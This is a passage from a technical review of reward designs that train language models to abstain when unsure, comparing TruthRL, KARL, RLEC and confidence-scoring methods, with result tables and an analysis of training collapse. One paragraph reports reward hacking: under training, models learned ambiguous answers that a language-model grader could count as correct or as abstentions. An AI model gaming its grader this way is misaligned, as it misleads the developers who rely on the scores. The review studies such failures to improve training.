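| | Binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 37 |
| | Ternary | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60 |
| Llama, retrieval | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 41 |
| | Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 52 |
| | Ternary | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 70 |
| Qwen, no retrieval | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 27 |
| | Binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 29 |
| | Ternary | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 59 |
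| Qwen, retrieval | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | 45 |
| | Binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 | 49 |
| | Ternary | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 72 |

Binary training produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with binary training, ternary training lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 10 points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. Its total score is higher than binary training's in all four settings when the error penalty is above about 0.3. The ternary models also abstained selectively, since their accuracy on the questions they answered was at least 20 points higher than the untrained model's. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary Llama model abstained on 84.5%, while the binary one answered nearly all of them wrongly.

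Wei, Yang and colleagues rank methods by "truthfulness", which is accuracy minus the error rate. This equals the average ternary reward, so the ternary model was trained on the same measure used to rank it, and the separate accuracy and error rates are better evidence. Even by this measure, every ternary model scored below zero on MuSiQue, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Llama without retrieval got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong there, so only a third of its attempts succeeded, although its training favoured answering only when the chance of being right was above one half. The model still tended to abstain on this harder benchmark, but it did not keep exactly to that threshold.

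During training, abstention became more common in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. The reward still favours abstaining in the first group of eight above, which has two correct answers, so the paper isn't quite right that the reward penalizes abstention in every group with a correct answer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried to identify in advance what Llama did not know. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was correct, gave abstaining a reward of +1. With retrieval, this raised the binary arm's average truthfulness from 4.5 to 11.7 but lowered the ternary arm's from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training.

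### Changing the size of the abstention reward

A further TruthRL test on CRAG with retrieval compared Llama models trained with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. These rewards correspond to error penalties $L$ of 1/3, 1 and 3. As the abstention reward rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. The paper concludes that the neutral reward of 0 is best, which is true at $L = 1$, the penalty its measure uses. At $L = 3$, the model trained with 0.5 scores about 3 points per 100 questions and the neutral one about −2.

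In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, with different rewards for abstaining. They used about 8,000 medical entrance-exam questions from MedMCQA and added "I don't know" to each question's four options. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

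| Abstention reward | Equivalent $L$ | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

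Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to abstention rewards. But the two models also come from different families and differ in accuracy, which could explain much of the contrast. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 71%. An abstention reward of 0.3 sets the threshold for answering at 65%. If a model can't tell which questions it will get right, its best policy is to abstain on everything at Granite's accuracy and answer everything at Qwen's. Granite's constant abstention may therefore be close to the best response to the reward, although training can also lead to constant abstention in a model that still knows many answers.

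The table is less favourable to Qwen's training than the paper suggests. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Qwen lost almost 10 points of accuracy and made as many errors as before, so its result is worse whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Only the reward of 0.3 clearly reduced errors. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

### Teaching abstention before reinforcement learning

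Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions in a set of competition mathematics problems, even when prompted to answer only if certain. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, and it got 66% right and 34% wrong. Nearly every group of sampled responses during training had contained no abstentions, so the abstention reward was almost never applied.

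Jha and colleagues therefore added a supervised fine-tuning stage. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". In the other, which follows an earlier method called R-Tuning, they replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. After the random version and then reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of the mathematics problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

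That halves the untrained model's error rate, which the paper presents as a success, but reinforcement learning alone did better by most standards. Per 100 questions, the extra stage avoided 8 errors but lost 31 correct answers compared with reinforcement learning alone, which is worthwhile only if $L$ is above about 4. The model was also right on a smaller share of the questions it answered (57% against 66%). Random labels train a model to produce the phrase but contain no information about which questions it can answer correctly.

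R-Tuning's labels do carry that information, but this version did even worse, with 21% correct and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the large share of "I don't know" labels, about 60%, from which the model did not recover. In the TruthRL comparison, a Llama model trained on CRAG using R-Tuning without reinforcement learning abstained on 91% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, while the one trained with the ternary reward abstained on 3% and got 85% right. A short supervised stage with few abstention examples might still help a model that never abstains, but neither study tested this.

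### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Each of these runs produces a model for one penalty, so a developer who needs several thresholds would have to train and store several models. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this kind of training Reinforced Hesitation and built families of such models. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty $L$ from 0 to 10 cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%.

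Another option is to state the penalty in the prompt, but existing models respond unevenly to such instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points per error. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At $L = 100$, ten errors in 100 questions lose 1,000 points, while the other 90 answers can earn at most 90. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, though it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the proper weight.

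Training might strengthen this response if the developer draws a new threshold for each question, states it in the prompt and computes the reward from it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with thresholds between 0 and 1. The stated threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model abstained too often even at $t = 0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Their model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained only at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better overall than the one trained on changing penalties, which suggests that the changes acted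 partly as noise in training.

He and colleagues trace the failure in the experiment by Wu and colleagues to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Since most groups contain at most two outcomes, the division removes almost all the information about which penalty applied. Leaving it out creates another problem, because the penalty is 9 at $t = 0.9$ and 99 at $t = 0.99$, and a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the update. Their method, RLEC, subtracts only the mean and multiplies all three rewards by a common factor:

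$$(1-t)^b \times \left(1,\; 0,\; -\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

The factor is positive, so the ideal learner's threshold is still $t$. Training starts at $b = 0$, where the penalties differ most, and gradually moves to $b = 1$, where no penalty exceeds 1.

At $b = 1$ the rewards are $(1-t, 0, -t)$, which is the $(1, t, 0)$ scheme shifted by $t$. Schemes that are equivalent under standard GRPO therefore behave differently here. With a single threshold, rescaling the rewards only changes the step size, but with many thresholds in one run, it changes how much each threshold influences the model. When He and colleagues kept $b$ at 1 throughout, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds.

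The full method worked on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Restoring the division made abstention rates nearly identical across thresholds again, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis. The control is still imprecise, since 81% accuracy falls short of the 90% specified in the prompt.

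### Who should set the penalty

$L$ is the estimated harm of a wrong answer divided by the estimated benefit of a correct one, both compared with giving no answer. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, and they take into account the effort of checking an answer. A wrong line of code that a test catches in seconds should have a smaller penalty than a wrong drug dose that nobody checks.

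The person asking often knows best how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer, but rarely says how confident the model should be before it answers. Some errors also harm other people, such as the patient of a doctor who wants quick answers. It would be sensible for the developer to set a default confidence threshold that users can adjust within limits. This requires one model to adjust when it abstains to match many different penalties for wrong answers, which so far works only roughly.

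People may also find it easier to say how many errors they can tolerate than to choose a confidence threshold. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a tolerated error rate and finds the confidence threshold that allows the most answers within it. This can allow answers that a fixed threshold would withhold. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right on each question in half of a set and an 85% chance on each of the rest. A fixed threshold of 0.9 withholds answers to the harder half, while a tolerated error rate of 10% allows every answer because the average error rate is 8%. The model answers more questions this way, but whether it answers a given question depends on the others in the set, which is hard to justify to someone who asked one of the harder ones.

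### False beliefs that the reward leaves in place

Choosing the penalty $L$ well does not help when a model is confident in a false claim, such as the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If the model is 95% confident in the myth and follows its threshold, it abstains only when $L$ is above 19, and it then also withholds every true answer in which it is 95% confident.

Training on the question itself can change the response, but the abstention reward still does not teach the model the correct answer. Suppose seven of eight responses repeat the myth and one is "I don't know". The abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each false answer has −0.38, so the model learns to abstain. It learns that the Wall is not visible only if some response says so, and then the reward for correct answers reinforces that response, as it would under a binary scheme.

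The TruthRL results fit this account. Without retrieval, ternary training did not raise average accuracy for either model, so errors fell sharply because the models abstained more, not because they answered more questions correctly. Llama's accuracy rose only with retrieval, where the documents could supply a fact the model lacked or correct one it had wrong.

He and colleagues found an even clearer limit in tests on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Their 30-billion-parameter model was right on 8.3% of the questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its accuracy fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the stated threshold, which implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right. It abstained more than a model trained on correctness alone, but hardly more often on the questions it would have got wrong.

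## How training under these rewards can go wrong

The threshold $L/(1+L)$ describes the best policy under a reward, but training may never reach that policy. Training updates the model in small steps, each based on a few sampled responses, and a step computed from one question also changes how the model responds to others. A run can therefore end with a model that abstains on questions it could answer correctly, or with one that never abstains, even when neither behaviour maximises the expected reward.

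### Abstaining before learning to answer

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions with TruthRL's ternary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell. The effect was worst with the smallest batch, 64 questions per update, where the model soon abstained on every question. All eight responses to each question then earned 0, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

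To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from two models. In most groups that contained both abstentions and answers, all the answers were wrong. Abstaining has a positive advantage in every such group as long as it earns more than a wrong answer, so training still reinforces abstention when the reward for it is reduced but stays above that threshold.

This push toward abstention is correct for questions the model will never be able to answer, but it comes before the model has learned what it can answer. With a binary reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else), the same Llama model's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. A model that mostly abstains misses much of this improvement because it produces few correct answers for training to reinforce. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

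The KARL method makes each response's reward depend on its group of eight responses. If at least one of the eight is correct, correct answers earn 1, and both abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this reward and half use the binary reward, which produces no update when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

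The table gives percentages on Natural Questions. The last column is computed from the others.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 41 |
| | Binary | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 56 |
| | Ternary | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 75 |
| | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 72 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | None | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | 34 |
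| | Binary | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 37 |
| | Ternary | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 70 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 52 |

KARL produces more correct answers than ternary training, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, it adds 7.8 correct and 5.2 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer, $L$, is below 1.5. For Qwen, it adds 14.4 correct and 19.1 wrong, which is an improvement only if $L$ is below about 0.75. KARL ranks first on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score in seven of eight comparisons across four benchmarks, but at $L = 1$, the penalty used in ternary training, the ternary Qwen model has the higher total on Natural Questions.

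Part of the difference arises because KARL changes both the best policy and how training reaches it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on a question, and it attempts an answer in seven of its eight responses and abstains in the other. At least one attempt is correct 79% of the time, and in those cases the abstention earns −1, the same as an error. KARL therefore discourages abstention on many questions that the model usually gets wrong. The results support the claim that early abstention reduces accuracy, but they do not show that KARL is better at every error penalty.

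### Losing the ability to abstain

Training can also collapse the opposite way, into a model that always answers. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, Llama completely stopped abstaining. The second stage rewarded abstention but could not restore it, because none of the sampled responses abstained. The final model answered 55.5% of questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly. Jha and colleagues had the same difficulty with a model that almost never abstained on competition mathematics.

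Easy training questions had nearly the same effect. Gao and colleagues used KARL to train Llama on questions the model already answered correctly about 90% of the time. Almost every group contained a correct answer, so the reward nearly always penalized abstention. On the ordinary test questions, the trained model abstained 0.5% of the time and got 51% wrong. Training on questions that Llama initially answered correctly about 10% of the time worked almost as well as training on the standard mixture.

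A model can also learn to avoid the choice between answering and abstaining. When a language model graded responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous responses, which the grader could count as correct if they included the reference answer and as abstaining if they did not. Gao and colleagues therefore search for phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining responses to the grader. But this search can count an answer as an abstention. Asked what would happen after farmers hunted the hawks that ate their chickens, the ternary model predicted more chickens and added that it didn't know the exact outcome, so its response counted as an abstention. Under this rule, a false prediction with the same ending would not be penalized.

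### Why the KL anchor may not prevent collapse

The KL anchor should, in principle, stop a model that began by answering most questions from ending up answering none. Che and colleagues show why it can fail. They treat the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability $a$. Its log-odds are $v = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and $v_0$ is the starting model's value. With $m = p(1+L) - L$ as the expected score of answering, the expected reward is $am$. The gradient of the full objective, including the anchor with coefficient $\beta$, is

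$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the anchor. Both are multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. As the answer rate nears zero, the anchor's effect in pulling the model back toward answering therefore vanishes, as does the reward's effect in pushing it toward abstention.

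As $v$ falls, the anchor's term in the brackets grows only in proportion to the distance from $v_0$. If answering loses 0.3 points on average and $\beta$ is 0.01, the two terms balance only after the log-odds have fallen by 30, which multiplies the odds of answering by about $10^{-13}$. Che and colleagues give a floor of the same size for this $\beta$, and training would take an extremely long time to reach even that.

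The anchor also penalizes constant abstention only slightly. If the starting model answers with a probability of 88%, a model that always abstains has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.12) \approx 2.1$ from it. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.002 points. The reversed divergence, which standard post-training does not use, averages over the starting model's responses instead of the trained model's. It would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero, which would keep the rate from falling much below the order of $\beta$.

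The collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one prevents it in the models that Che and colleagues analyze:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the average $p$ is below the threshold.
- The questions share a bounded readout. The same few parameters turn an internal signal of limited range into a decision to answer or abstain, so a change for one question affects the others.
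- Abstention is an action that the model samples during training.

Suppose a model trained at $L = 4.5$, where the threshold for answering is 0.82, has a 90% chance of being right on half the training questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering a question from the better half gains 0.45 points on average, so the best policy answers those and abstains on the others. But answering a question from the worse half loses 3.4 points on average, and answering everything loses about 1.5 per question. If a single parameter controls the answer rate on all questions, training will therefore lower it, and the model will stop answering even the questions it usually gets right. With a separate parameter for each question, training would raise the answer rate on the better half and lower it on the worse half, approaching the threshold rule.

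Other parameters could separate the two halves, but their gradients also contain the factor $a(1-a)$, so recovery is possible in theory but very slow. In a simulation with these values and a strong signal of which half each question belonged to, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions, but the trained gate answered none by the end of the run.

### A rising reward can hide the collapse

The average reward rises throughout this process. It starts below zero because the model loses points by answering too often, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering.

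The gradient determines how fast the answer rate $a$ falls. Suppose $a$ is small and answering loses $D$ points on average. The log-odds of answering then fall at a rate of about $aD$, so $a$ falls at a rate of about $a^2D$, and $1/a$ grows by about $D$ per unit of training time $t$. The answer rate and the average loss therefore both shrink roughly as $1/t$. On a chart, this looks like a normal learning curve, with fast early gains that level off.

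### How GRPO can change the penalty

This $1/t$ law applies when training does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which speeds up the collapse while answers are still fairly common and changes the threshold once they become rare.

When a group contains only one answer, $L$ has no effect on that answer's advantage, as the previous section showed. Its average advantage in a group of $n$ responses is $(2p-1)\sqrt{n-1}$, so the threshold for answering is 0.5, as if the error penalty were 1. The table compares the intended score with this average advantage for $L = 4.5$ and groups of eight.

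| Probability of being correct | Expected score of answering | Average advantage of a lone answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2.30 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | −0.65 | +1.06 |
| 0.9 | +0.45 | +2.12 |

When the probability of a correct answer is 0.7, the developer's penalty favours abstaining, but the update makes answering more likely. The same reversal affects every question with a probability between 0.5 and 0.82. When answers are more common, the update reduces the answer rate on these questions, as intended. According to Che and colleagues, the two effects balance at an answer rate on the order of $1/n$ for groups of size $n$, so group size determines how often the model answers these questions. The problem also occurs outside extreme cases, because at an answer rate of 10%, about two-thirds of the groups of eight that contain any answer contain exactly one.

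Removing the division, as He and colleagues do in RLEC, restores the intended penalty but does not remove the conditions for collapse. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples new ones, but this doesn't remove those conditions either. Each update has a stronger signal but needs proportionally more responses, so the reward's expected effect per sampled response stays the same.

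### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points. They restricted the first generated token to two options, one beginning an answer and the other a refusal, so that they could read the exact probability of answering. They subtracted average rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalization could not have caused the result.

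On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model still got 94% to 97% of the questions right when made to answer. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

Che and colleagues ran a control experiment to find the cause. They set the advantages to zero for questions the model usually got wrong but kept those questions in the KL penalty. The median then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

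A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 updates, then recovered to 1.0 between updates 6,300 and 7,900. This is consistent with the theory that the collapsed state is not permanent, but a run of a few hundred updates would end long before a recovery this late.

The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and state its confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. The reward combines a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence with a larger reward for being correct. Because every response includes a stated confidence, the gradient for confidence does not shrink with the answer rate.

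On the same questions, this training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 0.47 to about 0.8 and its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.69. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.98 coverage and 0.94 accuracy. However, Che and colleagues measured confidence by applying a linear classifier to the model's internal activations, and did not test confidence that the model states in its response. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the training principle than for a finished chatbot method.

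### How far the theory applies

The theorems do not cover an ordinary transformer. They allow the content of answers to change during training only if answers and refusals use separate parameters, whereas an ordinary transformer uses the same network for both. The experiments show that the collapse can still happen in a shared network, but they used only one family of models, forced the model to choose between answering and refusing at the first token, and trained on data built to meet the condition on losses. Refusals in free text, which can come after several sentences of reasoning, remain untested.

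Che and colleagues also have to explain why ternary rewards worked in TruthRL. They point out that TruthRL used $L = 1$, where the penalty GRPO imposes on rare answers equals the chosen penalty. They add that curated or retrieval-augmented data may not meet the condition that answering every question loses points. If the data do meet it, they say, a rising reward could itself be a sign of collapse.

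These explanations don't fit the ternary Llama model in the table from KARL. Before training, it was right on 41% of the questions it answered, so answering everything lost points at $L = 1$. After training, it answered 34.9% of questions correctly and 11.5% incorrectly, for a net score of +23 per 100 questions. A model collapsing into constant abstention approaches a score of zero from below, so this one was not collapsing. Losing points at the start is evidently not enough to make an ordinary model collapse. The outcome also depends on how well the model separates the questions it knows from the others, and on whether its accuracy improves in time.

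### A race between accuracy and abstention

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study that second factor. They consider a choice between a response that pays $b$ for certain and an attempt that pays $r$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. When GRPO subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, every group that contains both responses favours the attempt, on average, if

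$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Adding $L$ to each of the rewards $(1, 0, -L)$ puts abstention in this form. "I don't know" then earns $b = L$, a correct answer earns $r = 1+L$ and a wrong answer earns 0. The condition becomes $p(1+L) > L$, which is the familiar threshold rule $p > L/(1+L)$. The new prediction is that whether the model's average accuracy before training is above or below this threshold determines where the whole run ends.

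They tested this on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered and initially abstained on 2% of the held-out problems. At that accuracy, the condition holds for penalties below 2.34. Each run lasted 100 updates.

| Error penalty $L$ | Threshold | Runs | Abstention on held-out problems after training |
|---|---|---|---|
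| 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 1 | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, the models abstained even on problems that the starting model had solved in all eight samples. They wrote their abstentions in an ordinary answer line, with no restriction on the first token, so the result is evidence that collapse can also occur outside the set-up Che and colleagues used.

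The run at 2.93 survived, although its starting accuracy implied that it would collapse. It survived because its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 updates, and from then on answering earned more reward than abstaining. In the two runs at 9.38, accuracy rose to 80% and 77%, but the model stopped answering before it reached the 90% threshold. The race in the title is between the improvement in accuracy and the disappearance of attempts.

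Even the surviving models did not apply the threshold to each question separately. At $L = 2.93$, the model abstained on only 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight samples before training. At the lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems whose success rate had been below the threshold. Whether a model nearly always answered or never answered depended on the average accuracy, and the reward produced little selective abstention.

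### A checker and a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic problems in which it had to say whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. Answering that it did earned a reward of $b$ without proof. Answering that it did not earned $r$, but only if a program accepted the model's supporting derivation. To show that improvement determines which answer training favors, they also did comparison runs in which the second answer earned $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward for that answer was therefore the same at the start, but the model could not raise it by writing better derivations.

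At $pr/b = 0.95$, all four runs with the checker drifted towards the unproved claim and then recovered. After 160 updates, they correctly identified 68% to 85% of the statements that did not follow, while all four lottery runs fell to about 1% or less. The success rate on fresh problems had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87 in the runs with the checker, which lifted the ratio above 1. At a ratio of 0.80, every run collapsed, even with the checker. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run the lottery on the abstention task, but a penalized factual question has the same structure as long as training can improve the answers.

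An experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov bears on the shared readout that Che and colleagues assume. They trained two models to judge computer programs. A verdict of "correct" received a reward of $b$ without being checked, and a verdict of "buggy" received a reward of $r$ if it came with a valid counterexample. An update computed on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy programs 89% as far as an update computed on buggy programs did in one model, and 99% as far in the other. At $pr/b = 1.25$, the correct programs in the training set initially reduced one model's bug detection rate from 66% to zero, and the rate had recovered to only 39% when training ended.

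Something similar could happen when developers add unanswerable questions to a training set, as Song, Shi and Zhao did in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. "I don't know" is the right response to those questions, but reinforcing it could also make it more likely on answerable ones. The answer rate could then fall at first even if $pr/b > 1$.

### Starting with a low penalty

If collapse depends on current accuracy, a developer can train under lenient rewards first and make them stricter once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the logic problems. They trained a model for 100 updates at $pr/b = 3$, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. The success rate had risen to 0.87 by then, so the ratio was 1.06. In every later test, the model correctly identified 89% to 99% of the statements that did not follow.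 Models trained at the stricter level from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

The difference was larger on a harder version of the problems. Three runs with a preparatory stage ended at 78% to 82%, compared with 20% to 47% without it. The three runs with the preparatory stage all started from the same prepared model, so they are not independent tests of that stage.

The equivalent schedule for abstention starts with a small penalty $L$ and raises it later. In the GSM8K runs at $L = 0.59$, accuracy on answered problems reached 79% within 60 updates. At that accuracy, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining for any penalty up to about 3.8, compared with 2.34 at the start. The schedule could therefore raise the penalty somewhat, but not to 9. These experiments have not yet tested the schedule, and KARL's results suggest that the lenient stage could eliminate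 abstention altogether, leaving no sampled abstentions for the higher penalty to reinforce. KARL's first stage avoids this by using the binary reward on only half the questions.

### Adjusting the reward to each question

A fixed abstention reward is the same for hard and easy questions. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an abstention reward of $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. This reward is almost 1 on a very hard question and almost −1 on a very easy one.

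Changing this reward also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the answers' advantages. The table shows a group with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions.

| | Abstention reward 0 | Abstention reward $1-2\hat{p} = 0.67$ | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the correct answer | +2.12 | +1.54 | +2.12 |
| Advantage of an abstention | +0.71 | +1.15 | +1.37 |
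| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

The adjustable reward weakens the signal for the one correct answer, the response the model can learn the most from. TIAR instead calculates advantages from the ordinary ternary reward, then adds $1-2\hat{p}$ to the advantages of abstentions. Answers keep their original advantages.

The arithmetic is sound, but the experimental support is weak. Putting $1-2\hat{p}$ directly into the reward lowered Llama's average accuracy on AbstentionBench from 67.07% to 66.31% and raised its abstention F1 from 72.45 to 72.60. Abstention F1 combines the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of warranted abstentions it made. These figures come from single runs of 20 updates. In a separate comparison, TIAR had a better F1 than the plain ternary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. Adding 0.3 times the adjustment made both accuracy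 and F1 much worse than adding none or all of it, which could reflect unstable training.

TIAR also strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues say causes the abstention trap. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, $\hat{p}$ is 0, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 1 to 2. Pan and colleagues did not report a collapse, but they trained for only 20 updates, so their result is weak evidence about a longer run.

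### What to monitor during a run

Before training, a developer can make the model answer every question in a sample of the training set and compare its accuracy with the threshold $L/(1+L)$. If accuracy is well below the threshold, the model may learn to abstain on every question. Repeating the measurement during training shows whether accuracy is approaching the threshold. Each measurement has to include questions on which the model now abstains, because accuracy on answered questions can rise when the model stops answering hard ones.

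The average reward needs to be broken down into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model that always abstains earns an average reward of 0 under the rewards $(1, 0, -L)$ and $t$ under $(1, t, 0)$. An average reward that levels off just below that value while correct answers disappear indicates a collapse into abstention. The KL divergence is a poor way to detect this collapse because it stays modest even when the model answers nothing.

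Several other measurements can identify the cause:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Answer rate on held-out questions that the starting model reliably got right | It falls while accuracy with forced answers stays the same |
| Share of groups with exactly one answer | It becomes large while training divides by the standard deviation, so $L$ has little effect |
| Share of groups in which every response abstains | It approaches 100%, leaving no reward gradient |
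| Number of sampled abstentions | It approaches zero, so the abstention reward has nothing to reinforce |
| A sample of responses labelled as abstentions | They contain specific claims followed by "I don't know" |

These checks need to begin early. Bottman and Oblomkov evaluated their abstention runs every 20 updates, but the models Che and colleagues trained had collapsed within ten. A developer who saves a checkpoint every few updates at the start can go back to a model that still both answers and abstains, then lower the penalty or change the mix of questions.

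## Rewards on stated confidence

An abstention reward sets the threshold for answering during training. In the repair Che and colleagues proposed, the model instead answers every question and states a probability $q$ that it is right. Whoever deploys the model can then choose the threshold and withhold any answer whose $q$ is below it.

The threshold is useful only if $q$ is close to the real chance of being right. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on how accurately the model reports that chance.

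### Scoring a probability

Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule assigns a score to each combination of stated confidence $q$ and outcome $y$. The rule is proper if reporting the true probability $p$ gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared error $(q-y)^2$. Lower is better, and its expected value is

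$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero at $q = p$. The log score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so a wrong answer at 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty.

A proper scoring rule is a poor reward on its own, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence gets a perfect score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that already answered well and trained it on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to zero.

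### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues therefore combine the Brier score with the usual point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The table shows this reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence $q$ | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward at $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
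| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

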